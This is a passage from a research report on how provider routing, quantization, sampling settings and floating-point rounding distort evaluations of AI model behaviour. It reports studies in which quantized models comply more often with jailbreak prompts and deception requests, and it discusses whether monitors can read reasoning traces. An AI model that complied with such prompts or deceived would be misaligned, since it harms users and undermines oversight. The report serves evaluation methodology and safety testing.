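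nostalgebraist agreed with the distinction. The re-run compares garbled reasoning with legible reasoning and finds the garbled kind worse. It does not test what would happen if the model stopped reasoning when the text broke down. nostalgebraist suspected that Targon's gibberish was useless by that standard as well, but called this a hunch.

Jose's truncation experiment does address that second comparison, and it used QwQ, so the fault in R1's deployment does not directly undermine it. Jose thought his results for Qwen models depended less on the provider, though he was not confident. Later evidence partly supports him. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reran the QwQ test, and the traces scored at least as illegible as before.

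However, a high illegibility score did not always mean that a trace was unreadable. Several grader models gave considerably different scores when given the same prompt and QwQ traces. QwQ often switches to Chinese while reasoning, and traces with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to score high. But another model that translated a sample of the non-English passages rated almost all of them coherent in context. Traces in which QwQ repeatedly questioned and corrected its earlier reasoning also tended to score higher, although a monitor could follow them easily.

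This weakens the truncation result. If the cut-off point often marks a switch to Chinese or a change of mind, cutting there removes ordinary reasoning, and we would expect accuracy to fall. The same researcher also gave QwQ complete reasoning traces to answer from. It answered correctly more often when the traces were more "illegible", but the effect vanished after controlling for reasoning length.

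The grader's treatment of Chinese also affects the comparison between developers. It can raise the scores of models that sometimes reason in Chinese, such as QwQ, relative to models that stay in English, such as Claude. A perfect deployment would not remove this error. (Emmons and colleagues penalise a change of language on purpose, because they want to know whether the person who wrote the prompt can follow the reasoning.)

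Other parts of Jose's paper remain untested. Nobody has published a comparable re-run for R1-Zero, which is no longer available through an API. The R1 case also doesn't show that unreadable reasoning is always caused by a serving fault. The evaluation groups Apollo Research and METR have both seen it in OpenAI's proprietary models, in phrases such as "parted disclaim marinade".

### Why labels and a fixed provider were not enough

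OpenRouter shows the numerical precision at which many providers run a model, and researchers may treat high precision as a sign of quality. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita both served R1 at 8 bits, the precision at which DeepSeek released it, so the label gave no reason to suspect either provider. OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* describes a filter that restricts requests to chosen precisions, but setting it to 8 bits would not have excluded either one.

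The labels may have misled Jose. Before the re-run, he recalled that some providers had returned legible reasoning from R1, but that these were the ones marked as serving a quantized model. He thought the text was consistently illegible once he had filtered them out. If so, he mistook normal output for the product of a degraded copy. However, his memory does not quite fit the stored configuration, which specified Targon's 8-bit endpoint.

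In July 2026, a LessWrong forum post used Jose's paper as its main example of what can go wrong when researchers let OpenRouter choose the provider. About half of the AI safety researchers the post's author had spoken to did not know that providers could differ in this way. The post also cited logs of QwQ runs with the same configuration. In one run, 90 requests went to Nebius and 10 to DeepInfra, while in another, 15 went to Nebius and 85 to DeepInfra. A difference in results between those two runs could easily come from the providers.

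All of the R1 requests went to Targon, so switching between providers did not cause the result. Choosing Targon in advance would have produced the same gibberish, and the post acknowledged that a fixed provider is no guarantee.

The post drew sharp criticism for relying on reviews that its author had delegated to an AI model. One review claimed to count how many safety research codebases used OpenRouter unsafely. A critic pointed out that it had classed MathArena, a mathematics benchmark, as safety research, and the author later moved the count to a footnote with a warning. The count is not a usable estimate of how common the problem is. Another review marked Anthropic down for not promising to keep a model's weights fixed, although Anthropic's documentation does promise this. The critic agreed with the post's main advice, had assumed that everyone already followed it, and was surprised by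 how many researchers did not.

The critic also offered to bet at 100 to 1 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock would not degrade or swap a model, barring unexpected issues. Another reader replied with a prompt that Claude always answered correctly through Bedrock but only about 70% of the time through Anthropic's API. When the critic repeated the test, Claude Opus 4.6 put stray words such as "pigeons" into its replies through OpenRouter, even with Anthropic as the provider, but not through Anthropic's API. The critic maintained that the bet concerned deliberate, unannounced changes. These informal tests used very few prompts, but they suggest that the access route can affect the replies of proprietary models too.

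The capability check that Jose wished he had run would have helped if it were large enough. A study would need about 2,400 replies from each provider to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in correct answers (36.6% against 40.5%), and about 260 to have the same chance of detecting the difference in incorrect answers. A researcher who ran 100 questions once and looked only at the share of correct answers would probably have missed a fault that garbled a fifth of the reasoning.

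An easier way to check for a serving fault is to read some of the output. nostalgebraist, who had seen what R1 normally writes, suspected a fault from the examples printed in the paper. Reading can catch gibberish, but it would miss a fault that made a model refuse slightly more often, because the individual responses would look normal.

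## Does quantization change how safely a model behaves?

Quantization can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, but the number of bits does not predict the direction. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that 8-bit copies of three small models complied with harmful requests about as often as the originals. For two of the models, the compliance rates of the default 4-bit copies shifted by 6 and 10 percentage points, in opposite directions. Other studies report that refusal rates fell by more than 50 points, though other differences in set-up may explain part of the drop.

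### How quantization works

Developers have traditionally released models with 16 bits per weight. At that precision, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits it needs about 35, which fits on a single large graphics card.

The simplest method picks a step size s and rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of it:

ŵ = s × round(w / s).

Four bits can encode 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. With a step of 0.2, each weight in the quantized copy must be one of −1.6, −1.4 and so on up to 1.4.

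| Original weight | Divided by 0.2 | Stored number | Weight in the copy | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.82 | −4.1 | −4 | −0.8 | +0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.31 | 1.55 | 2 | 0.4 | +0.09 |
| 1.40 | 7 | 7 | 1.4 | 0 |

Eight bits can encode 256 values, so the step between values could shrink to about 0.011 and the values would still reach 1.40. The largest possible rounding error for these weights would fall from 0.1 to about 0.006.

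The largest weight sets the step size, so one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for all the others. Software limits this by giving each small group of weights its own step. In Kaya's default format, 64 weights share a step and an offset, and storing those two numbers raises the storage needed from 4 to 4.5 bits per weight. More elaborate methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to choose rounded values that change the model's output less. Programs for running models on laptops often use GGUF files, which come in formats such as Q4_K_M.

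A label such as "8-bit" may refer only to a model's weights or also to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each prompt. W8A16 means 8-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means both are 8-bit. The hardware can determine which one a user gets. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, ran 8-bit floating-point weights on Nvidia's A100, which cannot do arithmetic in that format, so the activations stayed at 16 bits.

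The timing of the rounding also matters. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model, from quantization-aware training, which includes the rounding in training so the model can adapt to it. A developer can also do much of the original training at low precision. With quantization-aware or low-precision training, the low-precision weights may be the only version the developer meant people to use.

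### Why average accuracy can hold while answers change

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared 16-bit models with copies quantized using six schemes. Average accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched from correct to incorrect or vice versa. The researchers call these switches "flips".

Like the rounding differences on shared services, quantization mostly changes answers where the model's top two choices were almost equally probable. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 2 70B's first choice was more probable than its second by an average of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Its wrong answers were therefore less stable, and one 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of them, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

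Suppose such a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Quantization turns 30 of the right answers into wrong ones. It also changes 53 of the 400 wrong answers, and if 40% of those become right, the model gains 21 correct answers. Accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, although 51 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Refusals can flip in the same way, because the first few words of a reply often determine whether the model refuses. When Kaya forced the first words of each reply, the 8-bit copies reproduced only 7% to 35% of the original replies word for word. The judged label, such as complying or not complying, changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 points. If a quantized copy answers a handful of prompts that the original refuses, that is therefore weak evidence that quantization has made the model less safe.

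Even routine software steps change some of a model's decisions. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which describes a family of models of the same name that choose between set options, reports that 8-bit copies agreed with the 16-bit versions on about 99% of 307,900 decisions. Merging a fine-tuned add-on into the 16-bit weights, which doesn't reduce the number of bits, changed roughly 60% as many decisions as quantization did.

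But flips between refusing and complying may not cancel out. A model that refuses 98% of harmful prompts has few compliant replies that could become refusals, so random changes would mostly make it less safe. Averaging over several models can hide changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average refusal rate for harmless prompts of 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but Qwen2.5-0.5B's rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell by 15.2.

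### What the safety studies found

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested 66 quantized variants of four models, using six methods. They also published human safety ratings for 4,268 answers to a new set of 1,067 difficult questions. No method was consistently the safest. At 4 bits, QUIK was safest for Llama-3.1-8B but did poorly on Mistral-7B, for which AWQ was safest. QUIK also cut Mistral's score on a factual question test from 71.8% to 51.9%, so Mistral's poor safety result with QUIK may partly reflect a general loss of ability. Reducing the weights to 2 bits did more damage, especially to Llama.

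The results also depended on the test. On a multiple-choice safety test, the 4-bit copies scored higher on average than the originals. But that test did not distinguish the normal Llama from a version modified to stop it refusing, so it was a poor measure of refusals.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger safety losses in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. The original Llama complied with 0.3% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Three of the paper's four methods fine-tune the model as part of quantization, using ten example conversations. When the examples were harmless, the 4-bit Llama copies complied with 17% to 42% of requests, and when the examples were openly harmful, they complied with 71% to 85%.

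The 8-bit copies did almost as badly, complying with 15% to 42% of requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples. Rounding errors are far smaller at 8 bits, so the fine-tuning probably caused most of the loss in safety. An inference provider that only rounds the weights would not cause this kind of loss.

The fourth method, AWQ, involves no fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tested it under sampling settings chosen to weaken refusals. Under those settings, the 4-bit Llama complied with 42.4% of requests and the original apparently complied with 29.8%, an increase of about 13 points. The original's 0.3% compliance rate is not a fair baseline because it was measured without those settings. The paper's text and results table also disagree on several figures, in one case by almost 15 points, so small differences between the methods mean little.

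Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a developer could skip safety tests if a quantized copy still wrote good answers. The audit covered six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and format. In nine combinations, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 12 points while answer quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ copies. The worst was a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.

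GGUF copies with 4 or more bits did far better. Their refusal rates, as graded by another model, changed by at most 3 points. The grader agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 on 89.9% of 11,470 items, and using Claude's labels instead did not eliminate any of the dangerous cases.

A difference in software could explain part of this contrast. The row counts imply that Kadadekar took the baselines from the GGUF series, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies came from Hugging Face. If so, the comparison may have changed the software, and possibly the chat template, along with the quantization method. The rise in Llama's quality score also suggests that something besides rounding changed, because rounding errors rarely improve a model's answers by that much.

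*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) covers deception as well as refusals. The 16-bit copy of Qwen3-4B went along with 42.7% of requests to deceive, and the 4-bit copy with 53.7%. With 300 prompts, that 11-point rise is about 2.7 standard errors if the two sets of replies are treated as independent. The 8-bit and AWQ copies differed from the 16-bit copy by 4 and 3 points, which could be chance. The 4-bit copy also complied with harmful requests more often than the 16-bit copy (19.0% compared with 14.7%), but the 8-bit and AWQ copies did so less often.

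Quantization can damage a model in a way that looks like a loss of safety, as happened with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. At 4 bits, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but 42% of its replies were incoherent and its score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%. When asked for an insult, it repeated variations of one sentence about "insinuations". A grader that records such text as compliance is measuring the model's loss of ability, since the text gives the user nothing harmful.

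### Quantization compared with random changes of the same size

Any change to billions of weights might disturb refusals, whether or not it comes from rounding. Kaya tested this by adding artificial errors to the weights, equal in size to those from 4-bit quantization. The tests covered Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B in two settings. In the forced start, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. In the free start, the model wrote the whole reply to one of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get past its safety training.

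When quantized to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of forced-start prompts, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. But its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

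Kaya then built three kinds of artificial copy for the first two models. The first, the mirror copy, reverses every rounding error. In the worked example, errors of +0.02, −0.05, +0.09 and 0 would become −0.02, +0.05, −0.09 and 0, giving weights of −0.84, 0.10, 0.22 and 1.40. The second kind shuffles the real errors within each group of weights, and the third replaces them with random noise.

| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
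|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, default method | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror of the default 4-bit errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled or random errors, mean of six copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 4-bit, MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

The table gives the change in compliance relative to the 16-bit model, in percentage points. The artificial errors changed compliance by close to zero on average, and reversing the real errors reversed the estimated effect. Neither result with reversed errors is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the result for the real 4-bit copy. Kaya also tested Llama with its rounding errors halved. The halved errors barely changed a standard measure of how well the model predicts text, but compliance with jailbreak prompts still fell by 5.8 points.

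Kaya concludes that the specific pattern of rounding errors matters, as well as their size. Individual artificial copies of Llama moved by as much as 7 points, some towards compliance and some away from it. One way to read this is that each quantized copy gets a random shift, and these shifts average out to zero across copies. A copy's rounding errors don't change after it is made, so the same shift applies to every request it receives.

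Six artificial copies per model give only a rough picture of that random variation. The grading was also uncertain. Kaya was the only human labeller, and those labels put Qwen2.5-3B's shift at 19.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 33. Kaya's default 4-bit shifts are too small to explain the 49-point gap between Nakao and Takemoto's two groups, but they could easily reverse the order of two models that score within a few points of each other.

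### Why the studies disagree

Earlier findings were also inconsistent. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reviews studies in which moderate quantization made models more resistant to jailbreaks, and others in which it weakened their safety training. Kaya cites an audit by Prasad and Pal in which some models refused more often after quantization.

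Much of the disagreement probably comes from treating "4-bit" as one thing. AWQ reproduced the shift in Kaya's Qwen model but not in Llama, while Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in either. Kadadekar also found little change in refusals with Q4_K_M in a different set of models, and together these results are some of the better evidence for a particular format. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning during quantization is another source of change.

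Quantizing to 8 bits is usually safer than quantizing to 4, but the method also matters. Dutta and colleagues tested two methods that reduced both weights and activations to 8 bits. On the exam questions, one changed 1.6% of Yi-34B's correct answers and the other changed 36.4%. Al Hakim and colleagues found that dynamic methods, which adjust the rounding scale while the model runs, were steadier than static ones, which set it beforehand.

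Model size probably also matters. Dutta and colleagues generally saw fewer flips in larger models, although 3% to 8% of Llama 2 70B's answers still flipped at 4 bits. Kaya's two models were about the same size but shifted in opposite directions, so size alone cannot explain the shifts.

The studies also tested models under different conditions. Qwen2.5-3B's behavior shifted only when Kaya forced the start of the reply, while Llama's shifted only when the model wrote the start itself. Al Hakim and colleagues tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found larger losses outside English, so an English-only study could understate the loss.

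Finally, graders can disagree by more than any plausible effect of quantization. For one of Kadadekar's copies, the refusal rate based on counting typical refusal phrases differed from the grader model's by 65 points. Kaya's grader marked 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start replies as harmful, while human labelers marked 38.3%, mainly because many replies stopped just as the model had begun to comply. The grader may also be quantized, as Kaya's was. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), 4-bit quantization of a model that scores other models' replies reversed 3.99% of its choices between two replies, although its accuracy changed by only 0.03 points.

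### Large models and agents

The main refusal studies above used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most used single prompts. Cross-developer comparisons often involve models with hundreds of billions of parameters, some of them acting as agents. Much less is known about how quantization affects these larger models, including when they act as agents.

Fu and colleagues tested whether models of up to 72 billion parameters could tell true statements from false ones. The 4-bit copies of the three largest models mostly scored within a few points of the originals. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 98.0% to 97.6% on simple statements and from 79.3% to 74.9% on disputed common-sense claims. These results suggest that large models keep most of their knowledge at 4 bits, but they provide little evidence about refusals.

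Jang and colleagues tested agents built on models with 9 to 35 billion parameters, using simulated customer requests for a telecoms company and a shop. Quantizing the models to 4 bits did not significantly change the final scores. In the telecoms tasks, Gemma-4-31B's score went from 66.7% to 65.4%, but calls to tools it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3% of its tool calls.

The score barely moved because the test allows ten failed calls before it ends a task, so the agent could usually recover. When Jang and colleagues counted only tasks completed with at most two failed calls, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit agents grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. The 4-bit agent made almost entirely the same mistakes as the 16-bit agent, but more often. Qwen-3.6 models, which rarely made these mistakes at 16 bits, were unaffected, and 8-bit copies showed no significant damage.

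This experiment measured reliability, and nobody has shown that quantization amplifies cheating or deception in the same way. Quantization could still distort a test of those behaviours. An agent that wastes calls on missing tools may run out of attempts before it can do anything harmful, or it may run into more obstacles that prompt it to cheat. Researchers who keep the tool logs can at least check whether the error rate differs between endpoints.

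### When 16 bits is the wrong baseline

Most of these studies treat the 16-bit version as the original model. Several of the best-known open-weight models never had a 16-bit release.

| Model | Precision of most released weights | How the developer got there |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 8-bit floating point | Did much of V3's original training at 8 bits; built R1 on V3 |
| gpt-oss | 4-bit floating point (MXFP4) | Included the rounding in the later stages of training |
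| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4-bit whole numbers | Included the rounding in the later stages of training |

gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking use low precision for the expert layers, which hold most of the weights, and keep the remaining layers at higher precision. Each model uses only a few of its experts for each token.

Converting such a release to 16 bits stores essentially the same rounded values in more space, so a provider that advertises R1 at 16 bits is not offering a more faithful version. A researcher who excludes all 4-bit endpoints would also exclude faithful copies of gpt-oss. The better baseline is the precision at which the developer released the model.

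A model served at that number of bits may still behave differently. A provider might convert Kimi K2 Thinking from its original 4-bit format to another 4-bit format, which would round the weights a second time. A stored weight of 0.4, rounded again with a step of 0.25, becomes 0.5. The developer trained and tested only the original version. The two R1 endpoints that produced different reasoning traces were both labelled 8-bit.

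Results for post-training quantization don't carry over directly to models trained for a quantized format, such as gpt-oss. Kaya's MXFP4 copy of Llama complied with jailbreak prompts 16 percentage points less often than the original, but Llama's developer had not trained it for that format. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with MXFP4 in mind, so its normal behaviour already includes the effects of the rounding.

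Outsiders usually do not know the precision at which proprietary models run, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not routinely publish it for their flagship models. Anthropic wrote in its technical report on its 2025 serving bugs that its models compute next-token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but it did not give the precision of the stored weights. The company's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand does not rule out low precision, since it could have served and tested a model that way from the start.

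Because a proprietary model's precision is unknown, a study cannot match an open-weight model's precision to it. The study can instead run the open-weight model at its released precision and treat the proprietary model's precision as part of the service being tested.

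## Can two models be run under the same sampling settings?

Two models often cannot be run under the same sampling settings. Several current proprietary models no longer let users set the temperature. Even when two services both allow it, the same value can have different effects. This matters for behavioural studies because temperature affects how often a model gives less likely replies, which often include misbehaviour.

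### What temperature does

Before each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The software divides the logits by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Suppose that a reply to a harmful request can start with only two tokens, "refuse" and "comply", and that "refuse" leads by 2 logits. The probability of complying is then

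1 / (1 + exp(2 / T)).

At a temperature of 1, this is 1 / (1 + 7.4), or about 12%. At 0.3, it is 1 / (1 + 786), or about 0.1%. At 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding), and the model never complies.

Lowering the temperature pushes each prompt towards its most likely outcome, so it can make a model look safer or less safe on a whole test, depending on the mix of prompts. For example, if "comply" leads "refuse" by 2 logits, the compliance rate rises from 88% at a temperature of 1 to 99.9% at 0.3.

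Suppose "comply" leads "refuse" by 2 logits on 10% of prompts for one hypothetical model, A, and on 40% for another, B. On the rest of the prompts for each model, "refuse" leads by 2 logits.

| Temperature | Model A complies | Model B complies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 40.0% | 30.0 points |
| 0.3 | 10.1% | 40.0% | 29.9 points |
| 1 | 19.5% | 42.4% | 22.8 points |

The gap changes by 7 points even though both models run at the same temperature each time. It shrinks to 20.5 points if A runs at 1 and B at 0, and grows to 32.4 if A runs at 0 and B at 1. Nakao and Takemoto's hospital study had a similar mismatch, because GPT-5 ran at its default temperature and most other models ran at 0.

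Top-p can remove the less likely reply. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives the example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a top-p of 0.5, the software keeps the first two, whose probabilities add up to 0.5, and drops the third. In the refusal example, "refuse" has a probability of 88% at a temperature of 1. A top-p of 0.8 would therefore leave only "refuse", and the compliance rate would fall from 12% to zero.

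The order in which software applies temperature and top-p also affects the results. With a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, software that applies temperature first raises the probability of "refuse" to 97% and then drops "comply". Software that applies top-p first keeps both tokens, and the model complies in about 3% of replies. Google Cloud describes applying top-p first.

### When the same number means two temperatures

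DeepSeek ran its V3-0324 model at a temperature of 0.3 in its own app and website. Many API users left the temperature at the default of 1.0, so the company made its API convert the number. According to the model card, the conversion is

T_model = 0.3 × T_API, for API values from 0 to 1

T_model = T_API − 0.7, for API values above 1 and up to 2.

A request for a temperature of 1.0 therefore ran at 0.3. Any other host could download the same weights and apply 1.0 as written. In the two-token example, the model would comply with 0.1% of requests through DeepSeek's API and 12% through another host, although both logs would show a temperature of 1.0. To run the model at 1.0 through DeepSeek's API, a researcher had to request 1.7.

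Defaults also differ, so leaving the field empty doesn't solve the problem. Atlas Cloud's *DeepSeek V3 0324* lists a default of 0.7 for the same model. If Atlas Cloud applies that number directly, the example model complies with about 5% of requests.

The model card dates from March 2025, and DeepSeek may treat newer models differently. But an API service can convert the temperature in a request before passing it to the model, as DeepSeek's did in this case. DeepSeek published its formula. If a proprietary developer converted temperatures without announcing it, outsiders would have trouble noticing.

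### Which models let researchers choose?

Proprietary developers have gradually withdrawn control over sampling. Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k with Claude Opus 4.7 (OpenRouter, 2026), and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. The Claude Haiku 5.5 entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warns that requests with these settings can fail. A later entry implies that the older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them, presumably only through API versions predating October 2026.

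Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause loops or worse reasoning. Google ignores the three settings from Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, and for later model generations it plans to reject requests that include them. TechDevNotes (2026), a site that tracks changes to developer documentation, dates the announcement to 21 July 2026.

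Whether OpenAI lets users change sampling settings depends on the model and on how much it reasons. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who tried to set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 got an error saying that the model supports only the default of 1. Another user found that the chat version of GPT-5 accepted the setting.

| Model | What a researcher can set | Default or developer's advice |
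|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Temperature, apparently only through older API versions | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5 | Nothing; OpenRouter ignores the settings | Not adjustable |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Nothing; a request with these settings can fail | Not adjustable |
| GPT-5 nano | Only a temperature of 1; other values fail | 1 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Temperature and top-p, but only with reasoning effort at "none" | Not adjustable while reasoning |
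| Gemini 3 | Temperature | Keep at 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite | Nothing; Google ignores the settings | Not adjustable |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, DeepSeek's API | Temperature, which the API converts | 1.0, which becomes 0.3 |
| Qwen3 with thinking, own hardware | Everything | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 |
| Qwen3 without thinking, own hardware | Everything | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 |
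| gpt-oss, own hardware | Everything | 1.0 in OpenAI's own test script |

The permitted temperature range can differ. AWS's *Request and Response* gives a range of 0 to 1 for Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, while Atlas Cloud accepts values up to 2 for DeepSeek's model.

Silently removing an unavailable setting is worse than returning an error, because researchers may not notice. A researcher who requests a temperature of 0 from Claude Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter gets ordinary random sampling and may still report greedy decoding. One quick check is to send an open-ended prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0. If the replies begin in many different ways, the setting probably had no effect.

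Google suggests adding explicit rules to the system prompt for more consistent output. This is reasonable advice for an app developer, but in a behavioural study it would replace a difference in sampling settings with a difference in system prompts.

### One number for all models, or each developer's advice?

The simplest policy is to run every model at the same temperature. This is easy to report and prevents researchers from picking settings that favor one model. Many studies use a temperature of zero because it also reduces random variation.

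However, a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding) can degrade some models' output. In its Qwen3 model card, Alibaba tells users not to use greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can worsen performance and cause endless repetition. Google gives a similar warning about Gemini 3. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr) uses greedy decoding in its experiments but acknowledges that it can cause repetition in a small version of DeepSeek's R1. In a refusal test, a grader may count such repetition as safe behaviour, as it may with an empty reply.

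Models run at the same temperature aren't necessarily equally random either, because some have larger gaps between their logits than others. If "refuse" led by 4 logits instead of 2, the compliance rate at a temperature of 1 would be 2%, not 12%. This difference is a property of the models, and a study should measure it.

Evaluators can instead use each developer's recommended settings. This tests a model roughly as its developer intended and avoids known faults. It also works for proprietary models that allow only one setting.

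Its main weakness is that developers choose these settings for quality, and the settings can hide rare behaviour. In the two-token example, "refuse" has a 95% probability at Qwen3's recommended non-thinking temperature of 0.7, and the top-p of 0.8 then removes "comply". A proprietary model with the same logits, running at a temperature of 1 without top-p, would comply 12% of the time, so the open-weight model would look safer only because of its settings.

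Researchers may also leave the sampling settings at their software's defaults, which differ between packages. Epoch AI compared four packages for running GPQA-Diamond and found default temperatures of 0 (for API models), 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0.

Recommended settings are the better choice for a main comparison, because a fair test should not make models repeat themselves and several proprietary models allow no other settings. Researchers can then rerun the open-weight models at a temperature of 1 with top-p switched off. If the ranking changes, the result depends on the sampling settings. The second run tests only the open-weight models, since researchers cannot vary the settings of a model that ignores them.

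Measured effects of sampling settings on capability tests are small. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same set-up varied about as much. A large effect is therefore unlikely for that model and test, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of 2 or 3 points. It is also weak evidence about refusals, because a single early token may decide whether a model refuses, while a model that reasons at length can recover from an unlikely word in a calculation.

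### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

The labels that Higton and colleagues collected through OpenRouter varied even at a temperature of 0, and rounding is part of the reason.

Most models compute in 16-bit formats, often BF16, where rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, and the computer rounds anything in between to one of the two. Yuan and colleagues give an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043. This is just over halfway to 1.0078, so the computer rounds it up. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it rounds the result down to 1, and after adding 0.0027 it rounds down to 1 again.

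The order in which floating-point numbers are added depends on the hardware and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). A different order produces slightly different rounding errors, which can change the output when two tokens are almost tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, chose a different word.

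Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at a temperature of 0 under 12 set-ups, covering two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The prompts and weights stayed the same. They then repeated the experiment in FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors.

| Standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
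|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The 9.2-point figure comes from a test of only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. The text varied far more than the scores. Over 90% of that model's MATH500 replies diverged at some point with BF16, compared with 2.2% with FP32. On the AIME problems, reply length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens for both reasoning models. This variation may barely affect a study that only counts correct answers, but in a study that searches reasoning traces for signs of deception, the text being searched is different each time.

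Computing entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. Engineers can also keep the order of the additions constant. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released software that gives the same result regardless of batch size but makes matrix multiplications about 20% slower. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the software's results still depend on the type of GPU and presents a method that removes this dependence. These remedies help researchers who run models themselves, but API customers can't choose the GPU or the batch size, so they can't rely on getting exactly the same output each time.

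Most studies don't need exact repeats. Yuan and colleagues advise running a model several times at a non-zero temperature and reporting the average with error bars. They tested this at a temperature of 0.7 under six set-ups. For the least stable model, the standard deviation of AIME accuracy between set-ups was 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 with 64. In FP32, the corresponding figures were 1.2 and 0.7, so most of the remaining variation on this test was probably ordinary sampling noise. Averaging over repeats reduces variation from both sampling and rounding, provided that rounding doesn't consistently favour one kind of answer.

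### The inference engine as a hidden setting

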